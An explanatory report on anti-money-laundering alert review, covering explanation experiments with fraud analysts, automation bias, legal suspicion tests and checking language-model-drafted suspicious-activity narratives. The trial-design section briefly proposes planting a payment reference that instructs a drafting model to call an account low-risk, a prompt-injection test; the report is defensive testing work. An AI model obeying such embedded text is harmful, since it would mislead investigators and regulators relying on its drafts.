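3. **Look for an innocent explanation.** The owner may be saving for new premises or paying suppliers from an account at another bank. The analyst checks the customer file and, if necessary, asks the owner without mentioning the alert.
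4. **Close the alert or record the grounds.** If the file contains a signed lease for larger premises and the savings match its cost, she closes the alert, even though the score is still 80. If nothing explains the money and much of it comes from people with no visible connection to flowers, she records those facts, which may meet the legal test of suspicion.

The third step works only if the explanation accounts for the whole anomaly, so the analyst should ask whether it would produce both the high credits and the low debits. The wedding season would explain only the high credits. Saving for a shop could explain the low debits, but not necessarily the extra income.

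Dutch banks still report "unusual" activity to their FIU and will switch to suspicious activity reports in July 2027. The Dutch Banking Association applies the same methods to both kinds of report, and by its description analysts assess whether the behaviour is plausible before forwarding an anomaly.

### Turning a new pattern into a rule

Suppose the bank finds several businesses like the florist and concludes that criminals are using them to store cash. The Dutch Banking Association says a bank must formally add a newly identified typology to its risk assessment, the document that lists the laundering risks it faces. The bank can then develop a targeted rule or a supervised model to detect the typology. A rule is more realistic at first, because a handful of cases is too few to train a model.

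The rule might raise an alert when a shop pays out less than half of what it takes in for three consecutive months and has no savings goal on file. The next analyst would then see the reason for the alert in the rule. Software can help write such rules. Jensen and Iosifidis describe a study that sorted about 2.4 million clients into seven clusters, labelled two of them risky, and used decision trees to restate the clusters as rules. A bank that did this would need to check how closely the rules matched the clusters.

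A separate, fixed rule also protects the bank if the method spreads, because it works however many shops use the method. An anomaly detector finds the florist because few other shops behave that way. If many shops began to hoard cash and the correlation between credits and debits fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the florist's score would drop from 80 to 16 even if its behaviour stayed the same. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser recommend estimating averages and correlations with methods that resist distortion by outliers, but these work only while most of the data are normal.

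### Does asking for a typology defeat the purpose?

A bank that closed every alert matching no known typology would never discover a new one, which is a convincing argument against requiring a typology at the alert stage. The American legal test does not require one either, so the analyst reviewing the florist's account can file a report without being able to name the scheme.

She still has to describe what the florist did. Otherwise, she might report anyone whose behaviour she didn't understand, and the FIU would receive reports about people who are merely unusual. Members of small groups would probably suffer most, because they differ from the majority. A family that regularly sends money to a country where few other customers have relatives may score high for that reason alone.

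Requiring a description may cause a bank to miss real signals that are hard to describe. For example, an autoencoder's error might be spread thinly over 200 features, and an analyst with twenty minutes to review the alert would reasonably close it. A bank could send a small number of these cases to experienced investigators and treat the work as research, without judging it by how many reports it produces. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* proposes a similar division, with a supervised model for routine ranking and anomaly detectors that look for rare patterns under a strict limit on alerts. If an investigator closes such a case only because she couldn't tell what was going on, the bank should not use it as a "not suspicious" example when training the next supervised model.

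## What experiments show about analysts who use explanations

Reason codes can pass every test of whether they match the model and still not help the analyst who reads them. To find out whether they help, researchers have to compare decisions made with the score and an explanation to decisions made with the score alone. If they compare them only to decisions made without any model, any improvement may be due to the score rather than the explanation. Few experiments make this comparison, and none published so far seems to have used money-laundering investigators. The closest experiments studied students who judged simplified alerts and professionals who look for payment fraud or phishing emails.

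### Students and simplified alerts

In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) tested whether SHAP helps people recognise false alerts. The alerts were unrelated to banking, although van Ipenburg worked at Rabobank, a Dutch bank.

In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether a model was right in predicting that certain people earned more than $50,000 a year. The model based its predictions on five census facts about each person. The students saw ten predictions twice, first with the model's confidence score and then with SHAP contributions added. They were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it. A further test showed that any real difference was probably smaller than five percentage points, which is stronger evidence than failing to find an effect. The mental effort they reported in a separate round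 also barely changed. However, five facts are easy to take in without help, and students may have been reluctant to change an answer they had just given.

The second experiment used 13 facts about Portuguese pupils and predictions about their mathematics grades. The 57 participants, mostly graduate students, each saw one set of cases with explanations and another without, and the two groups got explanations for opposite sets. SHAP again made no significant difference to accuracy, but this result is much less certain. The 95% interval for SHAP's effect runs from halving the odds of a correct answer to multiplying them by 2.6. The speed data did not fit the planned statistical test, so they support no conclusion.

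SHAP did affect the reasons people gave. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 participants who had seen that absences contributed a lot to the score mentioned absences, compared with 2 of the 20 without SHAP. Weerts and colleagues inspected only the largest differences, so chance may explain some of them. Still, an explanation can apparently change what an analyst writes in the file without improving her decision.

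### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, worked with three professional fraud analysts, using real payments to a large online retailer and the model the retailer already used. The retailer automatically approved payments with low scores and declined those with high scores, so the analysts mainly saw the uncertain cases in between.

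The analysts first worked with the transaction data alone, then with the score as well, and finally with the six features that contributed most to the score. These features were identified using SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, an older shortcut for tree models. The analysts reviewed 200 payments in each of the first two stages and 300 with each explanation method.

In a follow-up study, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) tested the same three analysts on payments they had not seen before, this time with 500 payments per arm (a group of cases reviewed under the same conditions). Two new arms served as placebos. One showed randomly chosen features, and the other showed facts unrelated to fraud, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. The last column of the table shows percent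 dollar regret, the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions.

| Information shown | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per decision, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds per decision, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
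| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| Data, score and random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| Data, score and irrelevant facts | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In 2021 the analysts were slowest but most accurate with the data alone. The score made them faster, but their accuracy fell from 62% to 51%, about what they would get by guessing, since half of the payments were fraudulent. Explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy, but the gain over the score alone was not statistically significant. The fall from 62% to 51% had a p-value of 0.08, which is significant at the researchers' threshold of 0.10 but not at the more common 0.05. Those two percentages are each based on 200 payments and have a margin of error of about six points at 90% confidence.

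In 2022 the score made the analysts faster and more accurate, and both effects were significant. Adding SHAP or TreeInterpreter explanations to the score slowed them by 14 to 16 seconds without a significant change in accuracy or lost revenue. The slight slowdown with LIME was not significant.

The 2022 times include a 600-second penalty for each payment that an analyst escalated to a senior colleague. Escalations fell from 5.9% with the data alone to 2.2% with the score. That drop accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per payment, so the score mainly saved senior colleagues' time. Without the penalty, analysts still took about ten seconds longer per payment with SHAP.

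### Why the two studies disagree

The most important difference is the share of fraud, which Jesus and colleagues (2021) raised to 50% and Amarasinghe and colleagues kept at the real rate of 15%. Analysts in the 2021 study approved over three-quarters of the payments at the score stage, as if fraud were still fairly rare. Approving that many would have worked much better with the usual mix of payments.

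The published error rates show roughly how much the mix matters. With the data alone, the analysts in 2021 caught 35.9% of fraudulent payments and wrongly declined 15.7% of legitimate ones. If 15% of payments had been fraudulent, their accuracy would have been

0.15 × 0.359 + 0.85 × (1 − 0.157) = 0.77.

This nearly matches the 76.6% in the later study. The same calculation gives 72% for the score alone and between 78% and 80% for the three explanation methods. The conclusion that analysts are less accurate with explanations than with data alone therefore depends on the artificial mix. The mix doesn't explain why the score lowered accuracy in the first study and raised it in the second, but the samples were small, so chance may explain much of that difference.

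Accuracy is also a poor measure of the analysts' work. With 15% fraud, someone who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, more often than analysts in any arm of the 2022 study. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore assigned a cost to each kind of error. For a $100 order, they counted $80 for declining a legitimate customer and $300 for approving a fraudster. If legitimate and fraudulent orders had the same average value, approving everything would lose about 13% of possible revenue, more than the analysts lost. The score improved accuracy mostly by reducing wrongly declined orders, the less costly error, so lost revenue hardly changed.

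The follow-up also let analysts escalate doubtful payments, as they would at work, whereas in the 2021 study they could only approve or decline them. Both studies introduced the score after the data-only stage, and the explanations last. The analysts may have become faster with practice, which would make the score look more useful than it was.

Neither study shows that explanations never help. In 2022, the analysts caught 49% of fraud with the score alone and between 38% and 41% with real explanations. Each arm contained only about 75 fraudulent payments, so chance could easily produce a gap this large, and a real effect of the same size could go undetected. The analysts mostly saw cases where the model was uncertain, so the studies also provide little evidence about explanations for clear high scores.

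### Random reasons and analysts' ratings

The control that showed analysts random features in place of real explanations is the most informative one for a bank that wants faithful reason codes. The analysts lost 9.0% of revenue with random features and 9.7% to 11.6% with real explanations, a difference that was not significant. If their decisions had depended on knowing why the model gave a score, random reasons should have made those decisions worse. They most likely judged the payments from the data and the score. One analyst reported having stopped using explanations that made no sense, and working faster as a result.

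The analysts noticed the difference in quality and were less confident with random and irrelevant explanations than with real ones. They said they were sure of their decisions 24% of the time with the score alone and between 27% and 36% of the time with real explanations. But this confidence did not correspond to better decisions, so a bank cannot learn whether its reason codes work by asking analysts whether they like them.

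Most evidence on explanations in anti-money-laundering work consists of analysts' opinions. Analysts at the Singapore bank OCBC told Zhang and colleagues that written narratives helped them form a first hypothesis faster than charts of SHAP values did. The bank did not test this against a control group. The same paper cites a finding that over 90% of non-experts considered such narratives convincing, which is a drawback when the narrative is wrong. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity*, 24 anti-money-laundering professionals rated explanations that traced the path of payments higher than lists of features, but the published results do not measure whether the professionals made correct decisions.

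Readers can also mistake ratings for performance figures. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), which describes a system that drafts compliance narratives, reports 70% effectiveness for the system's transaction analysis. This is the experts' average rating of 3.5 out of 5, expressed as a percentage. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) calls for evaluations that also cover fidelity to the evidence, usefulness to analysts and the risk of automation bias.

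*Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) measured the decisions of 14 analysts at two securities bureaus who were looking for companies that exaggerate their use of AI. The analysts were randomly assigned to use either their standard tools or those tools plus AI-generated evidence reports. Those with the reports detected 28.3 percentage points more of the true cases and worked 43.1% faster. But no group saw the model's verdict without the evidence, so the verdict alone may have produced the gain. The paper also states that 92.9% of the analysts with reports found them useful, which matches 13 out of 14, but 14 is the total for both groups.

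### How an explanation can strengthen a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation that careful thought would reject. An explanation can make this worse by giving the analyst an argument for the recommendation. If she sees only a low risk score for a corner shop, she may look for the cause herself, but if the screen adds "long account history, regular payments to suppliers", she may accept that as the answer and look no further.

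For explanations to improve people's judgement, people must also reject wrong advice more often, and that does not seem to happen reliably. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which written explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they overrode went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change small enough to be chance. If a bank got the same results with 1,000 recommendations to close alerts, 40 of them wrong, analysts would follow about 45 more correct recommendations and fail to catch about one more wrong one. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many needless investigations the bank would accept to avoid one missed report.

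In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues examined the psychological reasons people follow a model's wrong advice. They asked 200 people online to judge whether used cars were worth more than $15,000, with advice from a model that they had deliberately made wrong in some cases. About half the participants saw SHAP explanations. People who found the model more transparent trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with following wrong advice more often. After the researchers accounted for these two effects, people who found the model more transparent abandoned fewer correct answers for wrong advice. The researchers randomised only the explanations and measured trust and responsibility by questionnaire, so they cannot be sure which attitude caused which behaviour.

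Written explanations may be especially risky. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people believed plausible text without checking its accuracy or logic. It proposes showing supporting explanations mainly when a user's trust is low, since someone who distrusts the system is more likely to read them critically. A bank would find this hard because it has no direct measure of an analyst's trust from one alert to the next.

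Many experiments on automation bias use people with little reason to care about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found the bias and four that did not, though it appears to count one of the nine twice. The studies that tested experts on realistic tasks found weak evidence of the bias or none, so banks should not assume that their investigators behave like paid online participants.

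Professionals are affected too. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a test of a Microsoft agent, run by a Microsoft employee, in which 167 security analysts each reviewed 25 emails. A control group of 52 worked without the agent. Another 56 saw its verdicts and explanations, with the emails it classified as malicious at the front of the queue. The remaining 59 had the emails in the same order but did not know an agent was involved.

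Bono planted two errors in each queue. One was a malicious email that the agent labelled harmless, with a justification that fitted the content. Of the analysts who saw the agent's verdicts, 46% missed that email, compared with 17% of the control group. The analysts who saw verdicts had been told that 95% of the "not malicious" ones were correct, which was true in the experiment, so agreeing was sensible on average. Verdict and explanation always appeared together, so the experiment doesn't show which one misled them. The control group also differed in seeing the emails in random order, which may account for part of the gap.

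The other planted error was a harmless email that the agent labeled malicious. The two groups accepted this verdict at rates of 54% and 48%, which was not a significant difference. Bono concludes that analysts do not accept such verdicts uncritically, but each person saw only one such email, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

Bono recommends letting the agent close the emails it considers harmless, because analysts who check them mostly agree with it anyway. For a bank, his figures are another reason to hide the model's verdict from people who review its closures until they have decided. The influence of priority labels on an investigator at the European bank also supports this.

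There is also evidence that explanations can help. *Preference for Explainable AI* describes experiments in which participants acted as loan officers and used a model's predictions of default. In one, participants undervalued explanations even when these complemented their own information and made their decisions more accurate. An investigator who knows that the shop's rival has closed likewise has information that an explanation could complement. Analysts in the fraud experiments had little such private knowledge, since everything they knew about a payment was on the screen.

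### What may not carry over from fraud to laundering

Cardholders' disputes usually reveal fraud that a retailer missed, but a bank that wrongly closes a laundering alert may never find out. This makes laundering experiments harder to score, and investigators don't get the feedback they need to learn which reason codes to trust.

The analysts in the 2022 study got no feedback during the experiment. They said this differed from their normal work, where managers show them examples they got wrong. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts might learn to use explanations better with such feedback. Laundering investigators would have much less opportunity to learn this way, so in one respect the fraud experiments are more relevant to them.

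The fraud analysts' work also differs from a laundering investigator's. They took about a minute per payment and could see everything relevant on one long screen. A laundering investigator may have to search months of transactions, customer files and earlier alerts before writing up her findings. A reason code that directs her to the right month could save her far more time than it would save a fraud analyst, but a misleading one could also do more damage, because she can't examine everything.

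The consequences of errors also differ. Declining a legitimate payment can lose a customer, whereas needlessly escalating an alert mostly takes up staff time. A bank therefore can't use the retailer's measure of lost revenue and has to decide how much worse a missed report is than an unnecessary investigation. The experiments give banks good grounds for testing their reason codes, but banks can't predict from the results whether the codes will help investigators.

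### How a bank could run its own trial

A bank could run a trial with its own investigators on copies of past alerts in a test system, so that no real decision depends on the results. The trial needs at least four arms.

| Arm | What the investigator sees | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | The account and customer file | How well investigators decide without the model |
| Score | The same, plus the score | Whether the score helps |
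| Real reasons | The same, plus the reason codes | Whether reasons help beyond the score |
| Placebo reasons | The score, plus true facts that barely affected it | Whether it matters that the reasons are the model's own |

The placebo should use believable facts about the customer, because investigators would quickly notice odd reasons, such as the seconds in a timestamp. A bank that uses a language model to write up the reasons can add a fifth arm to test the text.

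Every investigator should work in every arm but never see the same alert twice, and the bank should vary the order of the arms so that the same one doesn't always benefit most from practice. The bank should also keep their workload normal. In the 2022 study, one analyst found the experiment less stressful than real work, and at least some analysts seem to have checked the explanations more thoroughly than usual.

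Since the bank rarely knows who laundered money, a panel of senior investigators has to supply the right answers. They should review each alert without seeing the score or the original decision, and with enough time to examine the whole account. The bank can then separately analyse the alerts on which they disagree.

If only four alerts in a hundred are reportable, 500 alerts will contain about 20 reportable cases, too few for a useful comparison. The bank can add more reportable alerts to the test, but it should then report two separate figures: the share of reportable alerts that investigators catch and the share of harmless alerts they escalate. It can use these to recalculate the results for its normal mix of alerts, as with the fraud data above.

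Three kinds of planted error would show whether investigators rely on the model too much:

- a reportable alert with a low score and reassuring reasons;
- a harmless alert with a high score and alarming reasons;
- a reportable alert with the right score but reasons that point away from the suspicious payments.

The bank could use the method of Bono, who took justifications from similar real emails and made sure that no detail obviously contradicted the email in question. If the system uses a language model, the bank could also plant a payment reference that instructs the model to describe the account as low-risk, since customers can write such text themselves. The bank should tell investigators that some cases are altered, without saying which, and give the control groups the same cases without the misleading output.

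The number of planted errors depends on the size of the effect the bank wants to detect. For miss rates p₁ and p₂ in two arms, the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level is

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where n is the number of planted errors in each arm. A difference as large as Bono's, between 17% and 46%, needs about 36. A difference between 20% and 30% needs about 290, which would be 14 or 15 per arm for each of 20 investigators. The real requirement is somewhat higher because decisions by the same person tend to resemble one another. A small bank could pool its results with other banks or test only for large effects.

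Before the trial starts, the bank should decide how to weigh missed reports against needless escalations. It should record investigators' time separately from any time that escalations add for their colleagues. It should also log which records investigators open, to see, for example, whether those who read a reason code about cash still look at the outgoing transfers. If real and placebo reasons lead to equally good decisions in a large enough trial, the bank could remove reason codes from investigators' screens and keep them for validators. If misleading reasons make investigators miss transfers that they would find without reasons, the bank should make its reason codes more faithful before it spends money on better wording.

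## Writing the grounds for suspicion in the report

Once a bank decides to report a customer, the reason codes matter much less. The police officer or FIU analyst who reads the report has no access to the bank's model and needs to know what the customer did and why it looks suspicious.

### The American test of suspicion

The test is in a Treasury regulation, whose current text is in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, part of the online Code of Federal Regulations. A bank must report transactions that add up to at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" at least one of three things:

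- The money comes from crime, or someone is trying to disguise criminal proceeds.
- The customer designed the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering, or its regulations.
- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or does not fit the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation.

The last of these fits the corner shop best. Nobody at the bank knows where the extra cash comes from, and deposits of $3,000 a day are weak evidence that the owner is avoiding the $10,000 limit. But he has tripled his deposits, and the analyst may look for a reasonable explanation and find none. This is also the only branch that expressly requires the bank to examine the facts, including the background and possible purpose of the transaction.

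"Knows" and "suspects" describe what people at the bank think. "Has reason to suspect" seems to also cover facts that should have made them suspicious, even if they didn't. An analyst who closes an alert without noticing the transfers to an unfamiliar company may therefore leave the bank in breach.

### Where "articulable" is the rule

American police law has a similar test. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the Supreme Court held that an officer who stops and frisks someone must be able to justify it with "specific and articulable facts" and reasonable inferences from them, not just a hunch. The officer in that case had watched two men walk past the same shop window repeatedly. Each walk was innocent in itself, as is each of the shopkeeper's deposits.

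For American bank reports, however, "articulable" is only an analogy. The word does not appear in the Treasury regulation. *Terry* restricts what the police may do to a person, who can ask a court to exclude the evidence if the officer lacked adequate facts. The regulation, by contrast, sets the point at which a bank must report, and also allows it to report voluntarily. The customer cannot object because he never learns of the report. The pressure on an American bank to state specific facts comes mostly from the guidance on how to write the narrative.

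Canada comes closest to requiring banks to articulate their suspicion. The statute requires a report when there are "reasonable grounds to suspect" that a transaction is related to money laundering or terrorist financing. According to FINTRAC, the Canadian FIU, meeting this threshold means that the bank can "demonstrate and articulate" its suspicion, so that someone with similar knowledge, experience or training would probably reach the same conclusion from the same information. FINTRAC says that a "gut feeling" is not enough, but that a bank does not need reasonable grounds to believe, which would require verified facts. The need to articulate suspicion is FINTRAC's interpretation of the statute rather than part of its wording, and Duhaime (2019), a Canadian lawyer, points out in *Reporting suspicious transactions* that FINTRAC's guidance is not binding.

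A score alone would fail FINTRAC's test, because a second analyst who saw only 0.97 could agree with the first by trusting the model but could not reach the conclusion herself.

The British test is in section 330 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 (*Part 7 Money Laundering*). A bank employee who knows or suspects, or has reasonable grounds for knowing or suspecting, that someone is laundering money commits a crime if she does not report it as soon as practicable. This applies when the information reached her through her work and could help to identify the person or find the laundered property. Section 331, *Failure to disclose*, applies the same test to the officer who receives such reports inside the bank.

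The British test does not require employees to be able to articulate their suspicion, but they must disclose the information behind it. The suspicion can be slight. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, says people must report suspicions that are "more than fanciful". It adds that, under guidance updated in 2021, prosecutors will consider charging someone for not reporting even without enough evidence that any laundering took place.

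### What FinCEN wants a narrative to contain

FinCEN (2003) advises banks to answer six questions in the narrative. "Who" includes the suspects' occupations and their links to one another. "What" covers the accounts and payment methods, and where the money came from and went. "When" includes the dates and amounts of individual transactions rather than just a total. "Where" includes the branches and any foreign countries. "Why" explains how the activity differs from what is normal for this customer and for similar businesses. "How" describes the method. If a customer appears to structure cash deposits and then wires the money out, the narrative should describe both steps, even if the alert concerned only the deposits.

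The guidance includes sample narratives, some from real reports with identifying details removed. In one that FinCEN considers sufficient, the owner of a small used-car lot and a second signer on its account each make three cash deposits of exactly $9,800 in June 2003, at two different branches. After each deposit, they move the same amount to another bank by cheque. The narrative gives the dates and notes that the account had never shown similar activity. It also states that the bank doesn't know where the cash came from or what happened to it at the other bank.

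One of the insufficient samples reads, in full, "We believe this customer is structuring to avoid CTR filing." (A CTR is the report a bank files on cash transactions above $10,000.) The suspicion may have been correct, but the sample gives the reader no facts to check.

FinCEN's *Suggestions for Addressing Common Errors Noted in Suspicious Activity Reporting* (2007) states that most inadequate narratives, such as "Wired $2,000 to Mexico," merely repeat information from the form's other fields. Some filers had also ticked a category such as structuring without giving facts to support it. The FFIEC warns in its guidance on report quality that failing to describe what makes the activity suspicious "undermines the purpose of the SAR."

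In an interview for Adams and Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* (2026), Maisha Horton, a senior criminal investigator at the US tax authority, makes the same complaint. She finds reports that "tell a story" the most useful. According to the article, a phrase such as "suspected money laundering" does little to help, while a good narrative shows that the bank considered other explanations. This is one investigator's view, reported by a law firm with clients to advise, but it matches what FinCEN has asked for since 2003.

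### A score is a lead

Banks use a score to decide which customer to look at. The score contains no dates, payments or names, so the FIU can't learn from it what happened. At most, it shows that the customer resembles people the bank once reported or, if it comes from an anomaly detector, that the customer is unusual.

A score alone may be enough to require a bank to file a report. If 97% of customers with this score turned out to be laundering money, the bank would probably have "reason to suspect" the shop, and ignoring the score would be hard to defend. But what the bank has to write in the report is a separate matter. Even a perfectly calibrated score would leave most of FinCEN's questions unanswered in the narrative.

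A software flag gives the bank a reason to review a transaction, but doesn't by itself start the 30-day filing period. Under FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, that period starts when the bank knows or has reason to suspect that the activity meets the legal definition of suspicious activity.

Suppose the model flags the shop on 17 April 2026 and the analyst concludes on 11 May that the activity is suspicious. The bank has until 10 June to file. If the filing period had started with the flag, the deadline would have been 17 May. The extra 30 days for identifying a suspect do not apply, because the bank knows who owns the shop.

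A bank can't use this rule to leave alerts unread. FFIEC expects the bank to finish reviewing them within a reasonable time, which depends on the facts of the case. For matters that need immediate attention, such as an ongoing laundering scheme, the bank must also telephone law enforcement at once.

AI agents that investigate alerts make the starting point less clear. If an agent finishes its review on 17 April and writes that the shop's activity is suspicious, the bank may have had reason to suspect that day, even if a person doesn't read the finding until May. The guidance does not cover this case. A cautious bank would count from 17 April.

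### Two narratives about the same shop

The following narratives are invented and shorter than real ones. They describe the same customer, and the right-hand column gives the source of each sentence. The first narrative is based on the model's score.

| Narrative based on the score | Source |
|---|---|
| The bank's monitoring system gave this customer a money-laundering score of 0.97. | Model output |
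| The main factors were high cash deposits, round amounts and a new account. | Reason codes |
| This pattern is consistent with structuring. | None |
| The bank therefore considers the activity suspicious. | The score |

The second rests on the bank's records and on what the analyst found out.

| Narrative based on the account | Source |
|---|---|
| The customer, a corner shop, opened its account on 14 October 2025 and told the bank to expect about $20,000 in cash a month. | Account-opening file |
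| Until 3 April 2026, the owner deposited about $1,000 in cash each weekday. | Account statements |
| From 6 April to 1 May, he deposited exactly $3,000 every weekday at the Main Street branch, $60,000 in all. | 20 deposit slips |
| On 7, 9, 14, 16, 21, 23, 28 and 30 April, the shop sent $4,500 to Company B, which it had never paid before, $36,000 in all. | Transfer records |
| Payments to suppliers stayed at about $12,000 a month, so higher sales do not seem to explain the cash. | Account statements, then the analyst's inference |
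| The rival shop across the street was still open on 6 May. | Note by branch staff |
| On 7 May, the owner said that business was good but did not explain the payments to Company B. | Note of a telephone call |
| The bank does not know where the extra cash came from or what Company B does. | Customer file and a search of public records on 8 May |

In the first narrative, the only sentence that suggests a crime has no source. A deposit of $3,000 is not close to the reporting limit, so "structuring" may be wrong. An investigator pursuing the case would have to ask the bank for everything she needed.

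The second narrative gives her the name of a company, eight dated payments and an account at another bank to look into. The three-feature model of the shop used the cash, the round amounts and the age of the account, but the narrative's strongest grounds for suspicion are the flat payments to suppliers and the money going to Company B. The report is better because the analyst included evidence the model didn't use.

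The innocent explanations are unlikely but possible. For example, the owner may be buying stock with cash he never deposits. American law doesn't require the bank to rule this out, only to examine the available facts and know of no reasonable explanation. FINTRAC likewise doesn't expect a bank to verify the facts or prove an offence.

The bank may lawfully ask the owner about his business if it doesn't disclose that a report exists. National Law Review's *New Guidance Addresses SAR Confidentiality and Customer Communications* describes a joint statement that FinCEN and the banking agencies issued on 2 September 2026. On that same condition, it allows banks to discuss suspicious activity with customers and ask them for information. A bank doesn't break the rule merely because a customer could guess from the underlying facts that it may have filed a report. Banks that were afraid to ask now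 have less reason not to check for innocent explanations.

### Should the narrative mention the model?

Banks have some reasons to mention the model's alert in the report. FinCEN suggests summarising the red flags "that initiated the SAR", and the alert started the review. An FIU might also want to know if two banks reported the same shop because both use the same vendor's model, since the reports would then be less independent than they look. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) goes further, describing SHAP values and similar explanations as evidence that banks can embed directly in reports.

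British law requires the employee to disclose the information behind her suspicion. If she suspected the shopkeeper partly because the model scored him at 0.97, a literal reading of that requirement would seem to include the score. She can avoid most of this difficulty by examining the account until the facts there are enough to support the suspicion without the score.

The case against including the score is stronger. The reader doesn't know what 0.97 measures, how often such scores are wrong or which customers the bank compared the shop with, and she may trust the number more than she should. FINTRAC tells banks to avoid jargon and references that an outsider can't understand, and the name of an in-house model is a clear example. If the report leaked, details of the score could also help launderers avoid detection.

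American guidance on subpoenas offers a partial parallel, because it separates the reason a bank reviewed an account from what the review found. A grand jury subpoena should cause a bank to review the customer's account, but it does not by itself require a report. If the bank does file, law enforcement discourages it from mentioning the subpoena, and FFIEC wants the report to refer only to the facts that support suspicion. The main reason for leaving out the subpoena is that grand jury proceedings are confidential, which doesn't apply to a model.

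A sensible compromise is to mention the alert in one neutral sentence, such as "Automated monitoring prompted this review on 17 April 2026." The bank can keep the score and reason codes in its supporting records, and an examiner or investigator can ask for them.

### Tying a drafted narrative to the records

Many banks would like language models to write the first draft, because writing a narrative takes time and much of it restates the file. The American model guidance of April 2026 excludes generative AI, so banks have to set most of their own standards for checking these drafts. One useful standard is that every sentence should point to a record, as in the second narrative above.

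*SCAFDS* (2026), a design for detecting fraud between banks, allows a sentence about a suspicious transaction only if that transaction's SHAP value exceeds a set threshold. A sentence about a suspicious counterparty needs a SHAP value for that particular link between banks. These rules are meant to make every claim traceable to a number from the detection system.

This ties the narrative to SHAP values, which show how much a transaction affected the score, but not whether the transaction is suspicious or the sentence about it is true. The rule can also exclude the best evidence. The payments to Company B have no SHAP value in the three-feature model, so the draft would have to leave them out. The rule might suit a note to a validator about why the model raised the alert, but a report to the FIU needs links to deposit slips and transfer records.

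Links to records let the bank check a draft for unsupported claims. Software can recalculate each total and compare each date and name with the file. A person then has to check the wording, because a sentence can have the right numbers and still claim more than the records show. "The owner deposited $60,000 in amounts designed to avoid reporting" would pass the software check, although nothing in the file shows what he intended. Calling Company B a shell company would also be unsupported.

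Omission needs a check in the opposite direction, because a fact missing from the draft leaves no sentence to verify. The analyst can list the important facts in the file before she sees the draft and then look for each one. The bank can measure both kinds of error:

invention rate = unsupported statements / all statements in the draft

omission rate = important facts missing from the draft / all important facts in the file

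If one of a draft's eight statements has no support and the draft leaves out four of ten important facts, its invention rate is 12.5% and its omission rate is 40%. A bank needs both figures because a model can reduce its invention rate by writing less. The analyst's list of important facts should include those in the customer's favour. If the shop had signed a contract to supply a local school, a draft that omitted the contract could be accurate in every sentence and still mislead the FIU.

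### What evaluations of language models have found

Zhang and colleagues tested for both kinds of error at the Singapore bank OCBC, although the texts explained money-mule alerts to analysts and were not reports to the authorities. Evaluators rated each text from 1 to 5 on four qualities without knowing which model had written it.

| Quality | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.20 | 3.65 |
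| Fit with known mule methods | 3.50 | 3.35 |
| Completeness | 2.90 | 3.30 |
| Usefulness for action | 3.35 | 3.35 |
| Seconds per alert | 5.7 | 20.2 |

The more accurate model produced less complete drafts. The test covered only 20 alerts, all involving confirmed mules, so the differences may not hold more widely, but the result shows why a bank shouldn't choose a drafting model on accuracy alone. The team rejected another model, Gemma-3-27B, because of its accuracy and its processing time of about 40 seconds per alert.

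The ratings also have limits. A text counted as accurate if it matched the data given to the language model, including the ten features with the largest SHAP values, so it could score well while repeating a misleading reason from the detector. Qwen did best on completeness because it listed more red flags, but that is little evidence that a model would include facts that count against suspicion. Every customer in the test was a mule, so the evaluators could not see whether the models would write equally convincing texts about innocent customers.

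*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* measured two kinds of error in documents about alerts. A language model working alone had an error rate of 0.11 for numbers, such as mismatched amounts and dates, and 0.14 for invented or misquoted policy. When software first retrieved relevant evidence for the model, the rates fell to 0.06 and 0.05. The full method also checks and repairs the text and uses counterfactual tests, which change the evidence to see whether the answer changes with it. Its rates were 0.03 and 0.02.

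These are large improvements, but 0.03 could still mean many errors for a bank that files many reports. The 19 large American banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey filed over 640,000 reports in 2017. If 3% of that many drafts contained a wrong number, the banks would have about 19,000 faulty drafts to catch. The real figure could be higher or lower, because the test was on sorting alerts and a full narrative usually contains more numbers.

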